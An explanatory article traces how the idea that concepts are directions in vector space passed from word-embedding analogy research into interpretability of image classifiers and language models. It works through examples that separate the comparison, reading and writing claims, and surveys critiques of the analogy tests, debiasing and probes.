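# How the idea that concepts are directions passed from word embeddings into neural network interpretability

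## What it means to call a concept a direction

In research on neural networks, a concept direction is a vector that researchers take to stand for a human concept, such as gender, stripes or truth. The idea became prominent in 2013 through word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, networks that generate pictures and large language models, and it now underlies much of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Part of its appeal is that if a concept is a direction, researchers can find, measure and alter it with simple operations on lists of numbers. However, researchers have meant several different things by calling a concept a direction, and evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

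### Vectors, layers and linear classifiers

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 4). It can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number, or as the arrow from the origin to that point. The arrow has a length, here √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a direction, which stays the same if every number is multiplied by the same positive factor. Adding two vectors with the same number of entries means adding their matching entries. Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For these two vectors it is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The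 same arithmetic works for vectors with several thousand entries, even though we can't picture them.

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a vector, which is a list of numbers, from the layer before, forms weighted sums of its entries and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights. The vector that one layer produces for one input is called an activation vector, and the claim that a concept is a direction is usually about the space of these activation vectors.

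A linear classifier sorts the points of such a space into two classes. It computes the score w · x + b for a point x, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the score. The points that score zero form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. The vector w is perpendicular, or normal, to this boundary. Logistic regression, a very common way to choose w and b from labelled examples, also converts the score into a probability. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers fit to a network's activation vectors while leaving the network unchanged.

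### Comparison, reading and writing

The term "concept direction" covers three separate claims. The comparison claim is that if two inputs differ only in the concept, their vectors differ by some v that is the same for every such pair. In the familiar word analogy, for example, queen minus king roughly equals woman minus man. The reading claim is that a linear function w · x + b can recover the concept from an activation vector x. The writing claim is that adding a vector to the activations while the network runs changes the concept in the output, and ideally changes nothing else.

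In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) drew nearly the same distinction, calling the three notions subspace, measurement and intervention, and then proposed a geometry in which the notions agree. In a talk on that work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) recalled that he had wanted to learn whether the hypothesis was true and soon began asking what it meant. He said the three notions "a priori do not obviously have anything to do with each other".

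Comparison, reading and writing also call for different tests. For comparison, one takes many pairs and measures how well their differences line up. A mean difference, the average vector of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it, is not enough, because any two sets of vectors have one. For reading, the test is a probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen. Even a very accurate probe may have found something other than the concept. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could give weight to maleness as well. Writing needs an experiment on the running network, because a probe can show that information is present in a layer, but not that later layers use it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the formation of a representation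 from its use.

### An example in two dimensions

Small numbers are enough to pull the three claims apart. Suppose a layer has only two units, so that each activation vector is a point in the plane. Inputs without the concept average (0, 0) and inputs with it average (2, 0). Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with covariance 0.8. The covariance matrix, which records this spread, is therefore

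Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

for both classes. Let the points follow a normal distribution and let the two classes be equally common.

The mean difference is d = (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). The normal of the best linear classifier is Σ⁻¹d, a result that goes back to Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936. Σ⁻¹ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so Σ⁻¹d is about (5.56, −4.44), which points along (1, −0.8). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78, so the angle between them is about 39 degrees.

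The classifier gives weight to the second coordinate even though that coordinate averages zero in both classes and is useless on its own. The two coordinates share some variation, and the classifier uses the second to subtract that variation from the first. For example, judged by its first coordinate alone, the point (1.4, 1.5) is nearer to the class with the concept, whose average is 2, than to the class without it, whose average is 0. But a high second coordinate usually comes with a first coordinate that is high for the same reason. After allowing for this, the odds are about 85 to 1 that the point belongs to the class without the concept.

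Now suppose the next layer uses only the second coordinate. Adding the mean difference (2, 0) to an activation vector then changes nothing downstream.

| Direction | Accuracy when used as a classifier | Change in the second coordinate when added |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 84% | 0 |
| (1, −0.8), the classifier's normal | 95% | −0.8 |
| (0, 1), the only axis with a downstream effect | 50% | 1 |

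In this example, comparison can hold perfectly if each input without the concept has a counterpart with the concept exactly (2, 0) away. Reading is 95 per cent accurate, but writing with the mean difference fails completely. Adding the classifier's normal changes the output, but only through a coordinate whose average is the same whether the concept is present or absent. An experimenter who checked only whether the output changed would therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Writing succeeds only if the output changes as it would if the concept itself changed.

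If the next layer gave weight to the first coordinate instead, adding (2, 0) would move the average input of one class exactly onto the average of the other. The activation vectors in this layer, the pairs and the best probe would be the same in both networks. Analyzing the activations alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases, so the writing claim needs its own evidence.

### Where the gap comes from

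The shared variation in the example can also come from other concepts in the same space, rather than from noise. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature contributes to the activations, from its probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. They illustrate the difference with the features "cat" and "happy". In an example with invented numbers, each unit of "cat" contributes (1, 0) and each unit of "happy" contributes (1, 1). A text with c units of "cat" and h units of "happy" then has the activation vector (c + h, h), and the probe (1, −1) returns exactly c. The probe has to be at right angles to the "happy" vector so that "happy" doesn't affect the measurement. It therefore can't be parallel to the "cat" vector, which is not at right angles to the "happy" vector.

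*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes a single yes-or-no feature in the same way, with a normal n that separates the classes and a translation t that carries one member of a pair to the other. The two coincide if the feature is uncorrelated with every other feature, which cannot be assumed in general.

Brain researchers had met this problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) asked in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* when one may interpret a classifier's weights in terms of the mental process under study. A classifier of brain signals may give large weights to channels that contain only noise, just as the classifier above gives weight to a coordinate with no signal of its own. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked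 fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to brain scans. In the two-dimensional example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which restores the direction of the mean difference. The result is the pattern that accompanies the concept, but it does not show what the next layer does with it.

All of this assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, a probe can be even less accurate. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues this for probes fitted by least squares without regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits how much a probe fits noise. Fitting without it pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations hardly vary and whose link with the target is spurious. Moving an activation vector along these directions should not change the output faithfully, and in the experiments the probes' weight did concentrate on them. The argument does not show that regularisation leads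 a probe to the directions the network uses.

The angle of 39 degrees also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Suppose we double the scale of the first coordinate and halve the weight that later layers give it, so that the network's outputs stay the same. The mean difference becomes (4, 0), but the classifier must halve its first weight to keep its scores the same, so its normal becomes (0.5, −0.8). The angle between them is now about 58 degrees. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from this opposite behaviour that a probe and a difference between activation vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, which researchers confuse because computers store both as lists of the same length. A cosine similarity between them is meaningful only after we choose a way of measuring angles, and neither claim specifies one.

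In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested how much this matters in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. They looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, once with logistic regression and once with the mean difference, d. They proved that, with infinite data and a covariance Σ shared by both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹d. They fitted both directions on statements about which country a city is in, then shifted the model's activations along each one while it judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the confidence it gives to true ones, or the reverse.

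The directions found by logistic regression and by the mean difference had very similar accuracy as classifiers of the Spanish statements. In the model with 13 billion parameters, however, logistic regression scored only 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false, while the mean difference scored 0.77 and 0.90. Most of this gap disappeared in the model with 70 billion parameters, where logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99 and the mean difference scored 0.58 and 0.89. So in at least one network, two directions that classify about equally well differ greatly in their effect on the model, and the size of that difference varies even within a family of models.

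In the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark also tested the mean difference between texts with likely and unlikely endings, none of which stated facts. This direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 as an intervention, although it classified truth poorly overall as a probe. It may be a direction that changes the model's output about truth without detecting truth well, but the intervention may also have worked because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

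Researchers still use both recipes side by side, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). A reader who sees the phrase "the direction for" some behaviour therefore has to check which vector it refers to.

### Judging a handoff

The idea that concepts are directions has passed through several fields. In each handoff, one line of work takes up the idea from an earlier one, as shown by citations, shared authors or a reused method. A handoff may carry evidence or only a suggestion, and four grades help distinguish the two. In an invented example that illustrates all four grades, one team has found that the difference between the vectors for a noun's singular and plural forms is nearly the same across nouns in a word-embedding model. A second team studies a network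 that labels photographs of birds, and claims that "in flight" is a direction in one of its layers.

(a) The earlier result serves only as motivation. The second team cites the result about nouns in its introduction as a reason to look for a direction, but the evidence about birds would be just as strong without the citation.

A team can reuse another team's method with or without its controls. Suppose one team averages the vectors for plural words, subtracts the average for singular words, and checks that no other difference between the two groups could explain the result. A second team does the same subtraction with a network's activation vectors for pictures of flying and perched birds, but skips the equivalent check. Since most of its flying birds have sky behind them, its vector may stand for sky, which makes its result weaker than the first team's.

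The second team takes only its hypothesis from the earlier work and tests it with a prediction that could fail. It leaves some species out when calculating the vector, then predicts that adding the vector to the activations for perched birds of those species will raise the "in flight" score more than adding any of a hundred random vectors of equal length would. If that happens, the result supports the claim about the bird network, whether or not a similar claim holds for nouns.

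(d) The earlier finding makes the new claim more probable because the two systems share the property that produced the earlier result. Suppose the first team had trained its model repeatedly and found the common vector only when the model had one kind of final layer. The bird network has the same kind of final layer and the same training objective, and "in flight" is one of its labels. The result about nouns then gives some reason to expect a direction for "in flight" in the last layer before anyone has measured it, but much less reason to expect one ten layers earlier.

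Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and set of data. They warn that citing evidence from other layers or unrelated features can make a method look justified when the studies share no justification.

One handoff can earn several grades. The second team might cite the nouns as motivation, borrow the subtraction and then run its own test. The grades apply separately to comparison, reading and writing, since a handoff often changes the claim as well as the system. The first team's result was about comparison. Even if the final layer were identical, that result wouldn't establish that the second team can write "in flight" into the network, because pairs can differ by exactly the same vector in a network where adding that vector does nothing.

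## Differences between word vectors

In a word embedding, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "dog" and "cat". In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported that the differences, or offsets, between these vectors also follow a pattern. For example, the offset between "apples" and "apple" is roughly the same as the offset between "cars" and "car". They tested for this pattern with analogy questions.

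### The offset method

The vectors came from a recurrent network, a language model that reads a text one word at a time and predicts the next word. The network carries a hidden vector from word to word. At each step it multiplies the hidden vector by a weight matrix, adds the current word's vector and passes each entry of the sum through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the word vectors together with the other weights, and the training text has no labels for plurals or past tenses.

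The test had 8,000 questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", for example "good is to best as smart is to what?". All of them were about grammar, specifically comparatives, superlatives, plurals, possessives and verb forms. The method for answering them has three steps.

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute the point b − a + a*, in this case smart − good + best.
3. Return the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with that point.

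The method answered 34.7 per cent of the questions correctly with vectors of 640 numbers, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. Combining several networks to make vectors of 1,600 numbers raised the score to 39.6 per cent, with 62.2 per cent for verbs and 23.9 per cent for adjectives. Random guessing would score a small fraction of one per cent. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, scored at most 16.5 per cent on the same text. The paper's famous example, in which king − man + woman lands near queen, is not typical of this test, since none of the 8,000 questions was about gender.

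In 2013 Mikolov also published two papers with colleagues at Google on a family of simpler models, which became known as word2vec after their software. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) removed the non-linear hidden layer so that they could train on much more text. In their skip-gram model, the vector of one word predicts the words around it. Each possible neighbour has a second vector, and the probability of a neighbour grows with the exponential of the dot product between the two. They also wrote a larger test of 19,544 questions on 14 relations, which added capitals, currencies and family words such as "brother" and "sister". With the same training text and vector size, the recurrent network's vectors scored 9 per cent on the questions about meaning and 36 per cent on those about grammar, while skip-gram's scored 55 and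 59. A larger skip-gram model, trained on six billion words, answered 65.6 per cent of the whole test correctly. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using a single pair, added about ten percentage points. This average was a step from the difference between two words towards an axis that many pairs share.

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), the other word2vec paper, called these patterns "linear translations" and suggested that non-linear models may also tend to learn a linear structure. Its evidence was that the vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improve on the test as the training data grow. The near-linearity of the skip-gram model may therefore not be the only reason its vectors support such arithmetic.

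The evidence for this was limited. The tables in the earlier word2vec paper give results for recurrent networks trained on only one amount of text, 320 million words, and their accuracy rises from 12.7 to 24.6 per cent as the vectors grow from 80 numbers to 640. A recurrent network also adds in the word vector before applying the sigmoid, and the analogy test did not involve the hidden vector that the sigmoid produces. Interpretability researchers later studied hidden vectors of this kind.

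Rumelhart and Abrahamson had used the same geometry forty years earlier in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973). They placed animals in a space built from people's judgements of how similar the animals are. They proposed that someone who completes "A is to B as C is to what?" prefers the animal nearest to C + B − A, the fourth corner of a parallelogram, and people's rankings of the answers on offer largely agreed. The model looks like a precursor to word2vec, but there is no documented link between them. In their first word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues cite Rumelhart's later work on training neural networks, but not the parallelogram. Rumelhart and Abrahamson also gave people a short list of answers that did not include C, whereas a search through a whole vocabulary can return C itself.

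### Barring the input words

The first word2vec paper mentions in a parenthesis that the search discards the words in the question. A small example shows what this does. Suppose king is (4, 1), man is (1, 1), woman is (1, 0.6) and queen is (4, 0), and take these coordinates as they stand, without scaling the vectors to length 1. Then

king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 0.6) = (4, 0.6).

This point is 5.5 degrees from king and 8.5 degrees from queen, so king is the nearest word. The search returns queen only if we exclude king. The offset woman − man, which is (0, −0.4), has the same direction as queen − king, which is (0, −1), but it is too short to get from king to queen.

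A method that ignores the offset and just picks king's nearest neighbour would also meet the bar for getting the analogy right. Of the other three words, queen is nearest to king, at 14 degrees, with woman at 17 and man at 31.

Both problems occur in real embeddings. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the word2vec test on skip-gram vectors with every word allowed as an answer. The nearest word to b − a + a* was b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent, so the right answer was nearest in at most 2 per cent.

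For vectors of length 1, it is possible to say exactly how badly the arithmetic falls short in these cases. Write o for the offset a* − a, and b* for the right answer. The point b + o is closer by angle to b* than to b only if (b* − b) · (b + o) is positive. Since (b* − b) · b equals −½|b* − b|², this means

(b* − b) · o > ½|b* − b|².

Adding the offset must move b more than halfway to the right answer. If this offset is as long as the one from b to the right answer, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. Whenever the search returns b, the offset has not met this condition.

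Linzen grants that people would also exclude the input words, and so would not answer "king", but points out that excluding them weakens the test as evidence about the geometry of the space. He therefore compared the standard method, which excludes them, with simpler ones. On one set of vectors, the standard method answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and taking the nearest neighbour of b alone answered 24 per cent. The offset therefore contributes something, but how much depends on the relation. Plurals hardly need it, because a word such as "bananas" is already very close to "banana". For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone scored 70 per cent, and even moving in the opposite direction, to b + a − a*, scored 45 per cent.

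Linzen also reversed the questions. If a single offset leads from cities to states, its negative should lead back equally well, but accuracy fell from 69 to 17 per cent. An exact common offset is impossible for this relation, because Dallas and Houston are both in Texas and would have the same vector if each differed from Texas by the same offset. This problem does not arise for well-known capitals, because each country has only one, but accuracy still fell from 90 to 53 per cent.

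The method did worse on a broader set of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, from 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. It adds relations such as "happy" to "happiness", synonyms, opposites and parts of things. GloVe, a set of word vectors that Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) fitted to word counts, had scored about 75 per cent on the word2vec test. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) note in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that even the best GloVe model scored under 30 per cent on BATS. The two scores come from separate studies, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the questions, but the word2vec test contained many of the easier relations.

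Rogers and colleagues then looked at which BATS questions GloVe answers correctly. Accuracy was about 59 per cent for inflections such as "strong" and "stronger", 26 per cent for facts about the world and 8 per cent for derived words such as "govern" and "government". (The paper prints these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, but they must be proportions.) In general, the further apart the words were in the space, the worse the method did. When the input words were allowed as answers, the method again returned b most often, and it returned the right answer about as rarely as any other word. Excluding the input words can also rule out the correct answer, as in "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is "white".

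An embedding can fail this test and still contain the relation. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) recovered some relations that the offset method had missed. They trained a classifier to recognise the right class of answer, such as capital cities, and combined its score with similarity to b. For those relations, a reading claim held even though the comparison claim had failed.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also finds that the offsets are not similar enough for the addition to work, but it argues that this shows a fault in the test and not an absence of regularities. It proposes separate measures of whether countries and capitals differ in a similar direction even when mismatched, as in France and London, and whether correctly matched pairs, such as France and Paris, have more similar offsets than mismatched ones. By these measures, several popular embeddings do contain regularities.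 The distinction matters when working with mean differences, because a mean difference can record the gap between two classes without capturing any relation between their members. *Sentence Analogies* (2020), which extends the method to whole sentences, takes the simpler precaution of reporting scores both with and without the bar on returning an input sentence.

### The same patterns in word counts

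The recurrent network and word2vec both learn their vectors, which might suggest that neural training creates the regularities. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, compared skip-gram vectors with vectors that involve no training at all. They counted which words occur within two places of each other in 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Each word's vector has one entry for every possible context, such as "the next word but one is majesty". The entry is the pointwise mutual information

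PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))],

with negative values replaced by zero. It is large if word w and context c occur together much more often than they would by chance. Such a vector has several hundred thousand entries, nearly all of them zero.

Levy and Goldberg also rewrote the offset method. For vectors of length 1, maximising the cosine between a candidate x and b − a + a* is the same as maximising

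cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

So the arithmetic is a search for a word that is similar to b and to a* but dissimilar to a. It can be described using only these three similarities, without referring to a direction for gender or tense.

This form also shows why the method makes certain mistakes. For the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", it returned Mosul, another Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. In the skip-gram vectors, Iraq is a little more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631), and the larger difference outweighs the smaller one when the similarities are added. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied the two similarities they wanted to be high and divided by the one they wanted to be low. They also tried a third rule, which compares only the directions of the two offsets, x − b and a*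 − a. The table gives the accuracy of each rule, with the input words excluded as answers.

| Rule | Questions | Skip-gram vectors | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding similarities (the offset method) | 8,000 on grammar | 54% | 29% |
| Adding similarities (the offset method) | 19,544 mixed | 63% | 45% |
| Multiplying similarities | 8,000 on grammar | 59% | 57% |
| Multiplying similarities | 19,544 mixed | 67% | 68% |
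| Matching directions only | 8,000 on grammar | 9% | under 1% |
| Matching directions only | 19,544 mixed | 15% | under 1% |

Levy and Goldberg conclude that neural training preserves patterns already in the counts rather than discovering new ones. The results support this for the relations themselves. But the counts perform about as well as the trained vectors only under the multiplying rule, which is not vector addition. Under the offset method, the trained vectors still perform much better, so turning counts into short, dense vectors does seem to make the relations easier to recover by adding and subtracting.

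The last two rows fit poorly with the idea that concepts are directions. If a relation were simply a direction, matching directions should work well. It fails here partly because it doesn't require the answer to be near b, so a search from "king" can return a word for a female person who has nothing to do with royalty. It does much better when the candidates are already sensible. On a 2012 test that involves ranking given word pairs, it scored 45 per cent with either kind of vector, against about 38 per cent for the offset method. Levy and Goldberg learned from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig that the original paper had matched directions for this ranking test without mentioning the change.

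Why should addition work at all? Mikolov and colleagues gave the core of an answer in their second word2vec paper: the model turns dot products into probabilities through an exponential, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If the dot product of a word vector with a context vector approximates their PMI, then the dot product of king − queen with the vector for "he" approximates

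log [P(he | king) / P(he | queen)].

Suppose "he" is twenty times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen", and twenty times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Then the offsets "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with the context vector for "he". If such ratios match for every context word, and the context vectors span the space, the two offsets are equal. In real text the ratios match only roughly. For example, "bee" is more likely near "queen" than near "king", but no more likely near "woman" than near "man".

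Theorists have tried to derive the pattern from assumptions about text. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a topic vector drifts slowly through the text, and that words with a larger dot product with it are more likely to appear. The paper explains why vectors with few dimensions can fit PMI and why fitting them reduces noise, but it needs word vectors to be spread evenly over all directions, which critics consider too strong an assumption. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each word by a set of yes-or-no attributes that affect its co-occurrences independently. This model explains why an analogy survives even when every co-occurrence of its word pairs is removed from the text. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features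 and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for the training of a close approximation to word2vec, which learns independent directions one after another in an order determined by the statistics of the text. All of these explanations depend on vectors whose dot products fit word statistics.

### From an offset to an axis

The offset method uses a new difference for every question. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) instead derived one direction meant to represent gender throughout the embedding. They used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News and ten word pairs that differ in gender by definition, including she and he, woman and man, and Mary and John.

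For each pair they subtracted the midpoint from both vectors, which leaves half of the offset and its negative. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most. If oᵢ is the offset of pair i, the first component is the vector g of length 1 that maximises

(g · o₁)² + (g · o₂)² + … + (g · o₁₀)².

This component explained about 60 per cent of the variance, far more than any other. If the ten offsets pointed in unrelated directions in 300 dimensions, each component would explain roughly a tenth. If all ten offsets were equally long, 60 per cent would correspond to a typical cosine of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 between an offset and g, or an angle of about 39 degrees. The ten pairs therefore share a direction, but the words in each pair, such as "Mary" and "John", also have differences besides gender that are particular to that pair.

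The dot product w · g gives a gender score for any single word w, including words that have no opposite-gender partner. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" scored near the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" near the male end. The scores of occupations had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with people's judgements of how stereotypically male or female the occupations are. None of the ten pairs names an occupation, so this correlation is independent evidence that g measures something.

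The analogy in the paper's title is weaker evidence. To generate analogies, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for pairs of nearby words whose difference points the same way as she − he. This rule can never pair a word with itself, because the difference would be zero and have no direction. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) objected to analogies of this kind in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*. When the input words are allowed as answers, the usual arithmetic completes "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with "doctor". They argued that a test that rules out the neutral answer is a poor way to measure gender bias, though they did not deny that embeddings contain it.

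Bolukbasi and colleagues then used the axis to edit the vectors. For every word that should be neutral, they computed

w − (w · g)g

and scaled the result back to length 1. The new vector is at right angles to g, so its gender score is zero. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally far from each neutral word. Before the change, crowd workers had judged 19 per cent of the 150 best she–he analogies to be stereotyped, and afterwards they judged 6 per cent to be so.

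In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the edit had removed the gender information. They took the 500 words with the strongest male scores and the 500 with the strongest female scores in the original embedding, and sorted the edited vectors of these words into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original male and female groups with 92.5 per cent accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 edited words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender association of 88.9 per cent of them, compared with 98.3 per cent before the edit.

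The clustering result is the more informative of the two for claims about directions. Dividing points by the nearer of two cluster centres always produces a flat boundary, so some other direction in the edited space still separated most of the words. This can happen because "nurse", "receptionist" and "homemaker" share many contexts besides the ones that involve "she", and the edit removes only one of 300 dimensions. As in the two-dimensional example with correlated coordinates, the remaining coordinates carry information about the removed one. Later researchers responded by removing one direction after another.

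The ten pairs share the axis, and it predicts judgements about other words, so these findings don't show that it was meaningless. But being able to identify a concept from one direction does not establish that the concept is encoded only there. Gonen and Goldberg also did not test whether a later system would use the information that remained. The words they recovered may be stereotyped in part because of their subject matter, and a direction that separates nurses from captains could reflect workplaces as much as gender.

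### What other fields could take from this

The best-supported finding is that in embeddings whose dot products fit word statistics, some relations correspond to offsets that are similar in direction, though often too dissimilar for exact addition. This is a good reason to look for directions in another kind of network, but researchers have to test for them again there. The theory gives a stronger reason only if the new network's dot products are also tied to word statistics. The last layer of a language model converts dot products with word vectors into probabilities, so some of the argument may apply to it. A layer in the middle of an image classifier has no such connection to the counts of words in text.

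The controls are at least as useful as the equation. Researchers who adopt the offset can check whether a nearest neighbour does equally well, whether the relation also works in reverse, and whether correctly matched pairs agree better than mismatched ones. Those who adopt the axis can report how much individual pairs vary around it and try to recover the concept after removing the axis. None of these checks requires assumptions about language.

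Later papers have often repeated only the equation. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) begin with king − man + woman = queen as an example of the intuitive arithmetic of early embeddings, and say that this arithmetic offered both interpretability and controllability. They do not mention that the search has to exclude "king". The analogy experiments provide no evidence of controllability, since none of them added an offset to a running network to see whether its output changed.

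## Single neurons or arbitrary directions in image classifiers

In the early 2010s, researchers usually tried to understand an image classifier by examining one neuron, or unit, at a time. They ran many images through the trained network, picked out those that activated the unit most strongly and looked for what these images had in common. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned this method by comparing single units with random directions. This was the first experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper best known for adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

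### The random-direction experiment

The activation of unit i in a layer is the dot product φ(x) · eᵢ, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x and eᵢ is the vector with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. The usual method is to look for images that make this activation as large as possible. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and looked for images with the largest φ(x) · v. They did this with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. None of the images had been used in training.

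The images in each set seemed to share a theme, whether the set came from a unit or a random direction. Among the digits, one unit appeared to respond to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole carries the meaning.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* cites the first word2vec paper in its introduction and says that Mikolov and colleagues had recently reached a "similar, but even stronger" conclusion about words. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both *Intriguing properties* and the second word2vec paper, which came out two months earlier. The citation and the shared author make this the first documented case of the idea passing from word embeddings to vision.

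The two conclusions are less similar than that remark suggests. The analogy experiments used offsets between particular words and did not test random directions. They also compared words with each other, whereas the image classifier experiments took a large φ(x) · v as a sign that an image had some property.

### When coordinates are arbitrary

Szegedy and colleagues also argued that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to carry meaning. This holds for the skip-gram model, whose predictions depend only on dot products between word and context vectors. For example, a word vector (2, 0) and a context vector (1, 1) have a dot product of 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), and their dot product is still 2. Rotating all the model's vectors together therefore changes their coordinates but not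 the predictions. If the first coordinate tracked gender before the rotation, it no longer does, but the offset from "man" to "woman" rotates with the other vectors and still captures gender equally well.

The argument fails when a function acts on each coordinate separately. Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two images produce (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) just before the ReLU. The ReLU changes these to (0, 1) and (0, 2), which still differ. If we first rotate both by 45 degrees, they become (−1.41, 0) and (−2.83, 0), and the ReLU changes both to (0, 0), so later layers can't recover the difference, whatever their weights.

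In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear transformations before an activation function have an invertible counterpart after it. Without an activation function, every invertible transformation does. With a ReLU, only transformations that reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers do. With a sigmoid, only those that reorder the coordinates do. The rotation argument therefore does not cover every word embedding, because the recurrent network in the original offset experiments used a sigmoid and its word vectors could not be rotated freely.

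A coordinate system that the architecture makes special in this way is now called a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that the neurons of convolutional image classifiers form a privileged basis and that word embeddings lack one. They stress that a privileged basis only encourages features to align with single neurons, and that features often don't. Without a privileged basis, the architecture gives no reason to expect alignment, but something else in training could still produce it.

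Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much the axes matter. They took a small image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random rotation just before a layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. They did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the errors were similar to those of a network whose early layers had never been trained.

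### The missing control

The rotation argument was about words, so the claim about images depended on the pictures. Szegedy and colleagues judged these by eye and did not report how many sets had a clear theme. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He objected that people are very good at finding a theme in a random collection. He cited a 2009 study in which people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. He asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of random images. His objection also applies to single units, whose images may look more coherent than they are.

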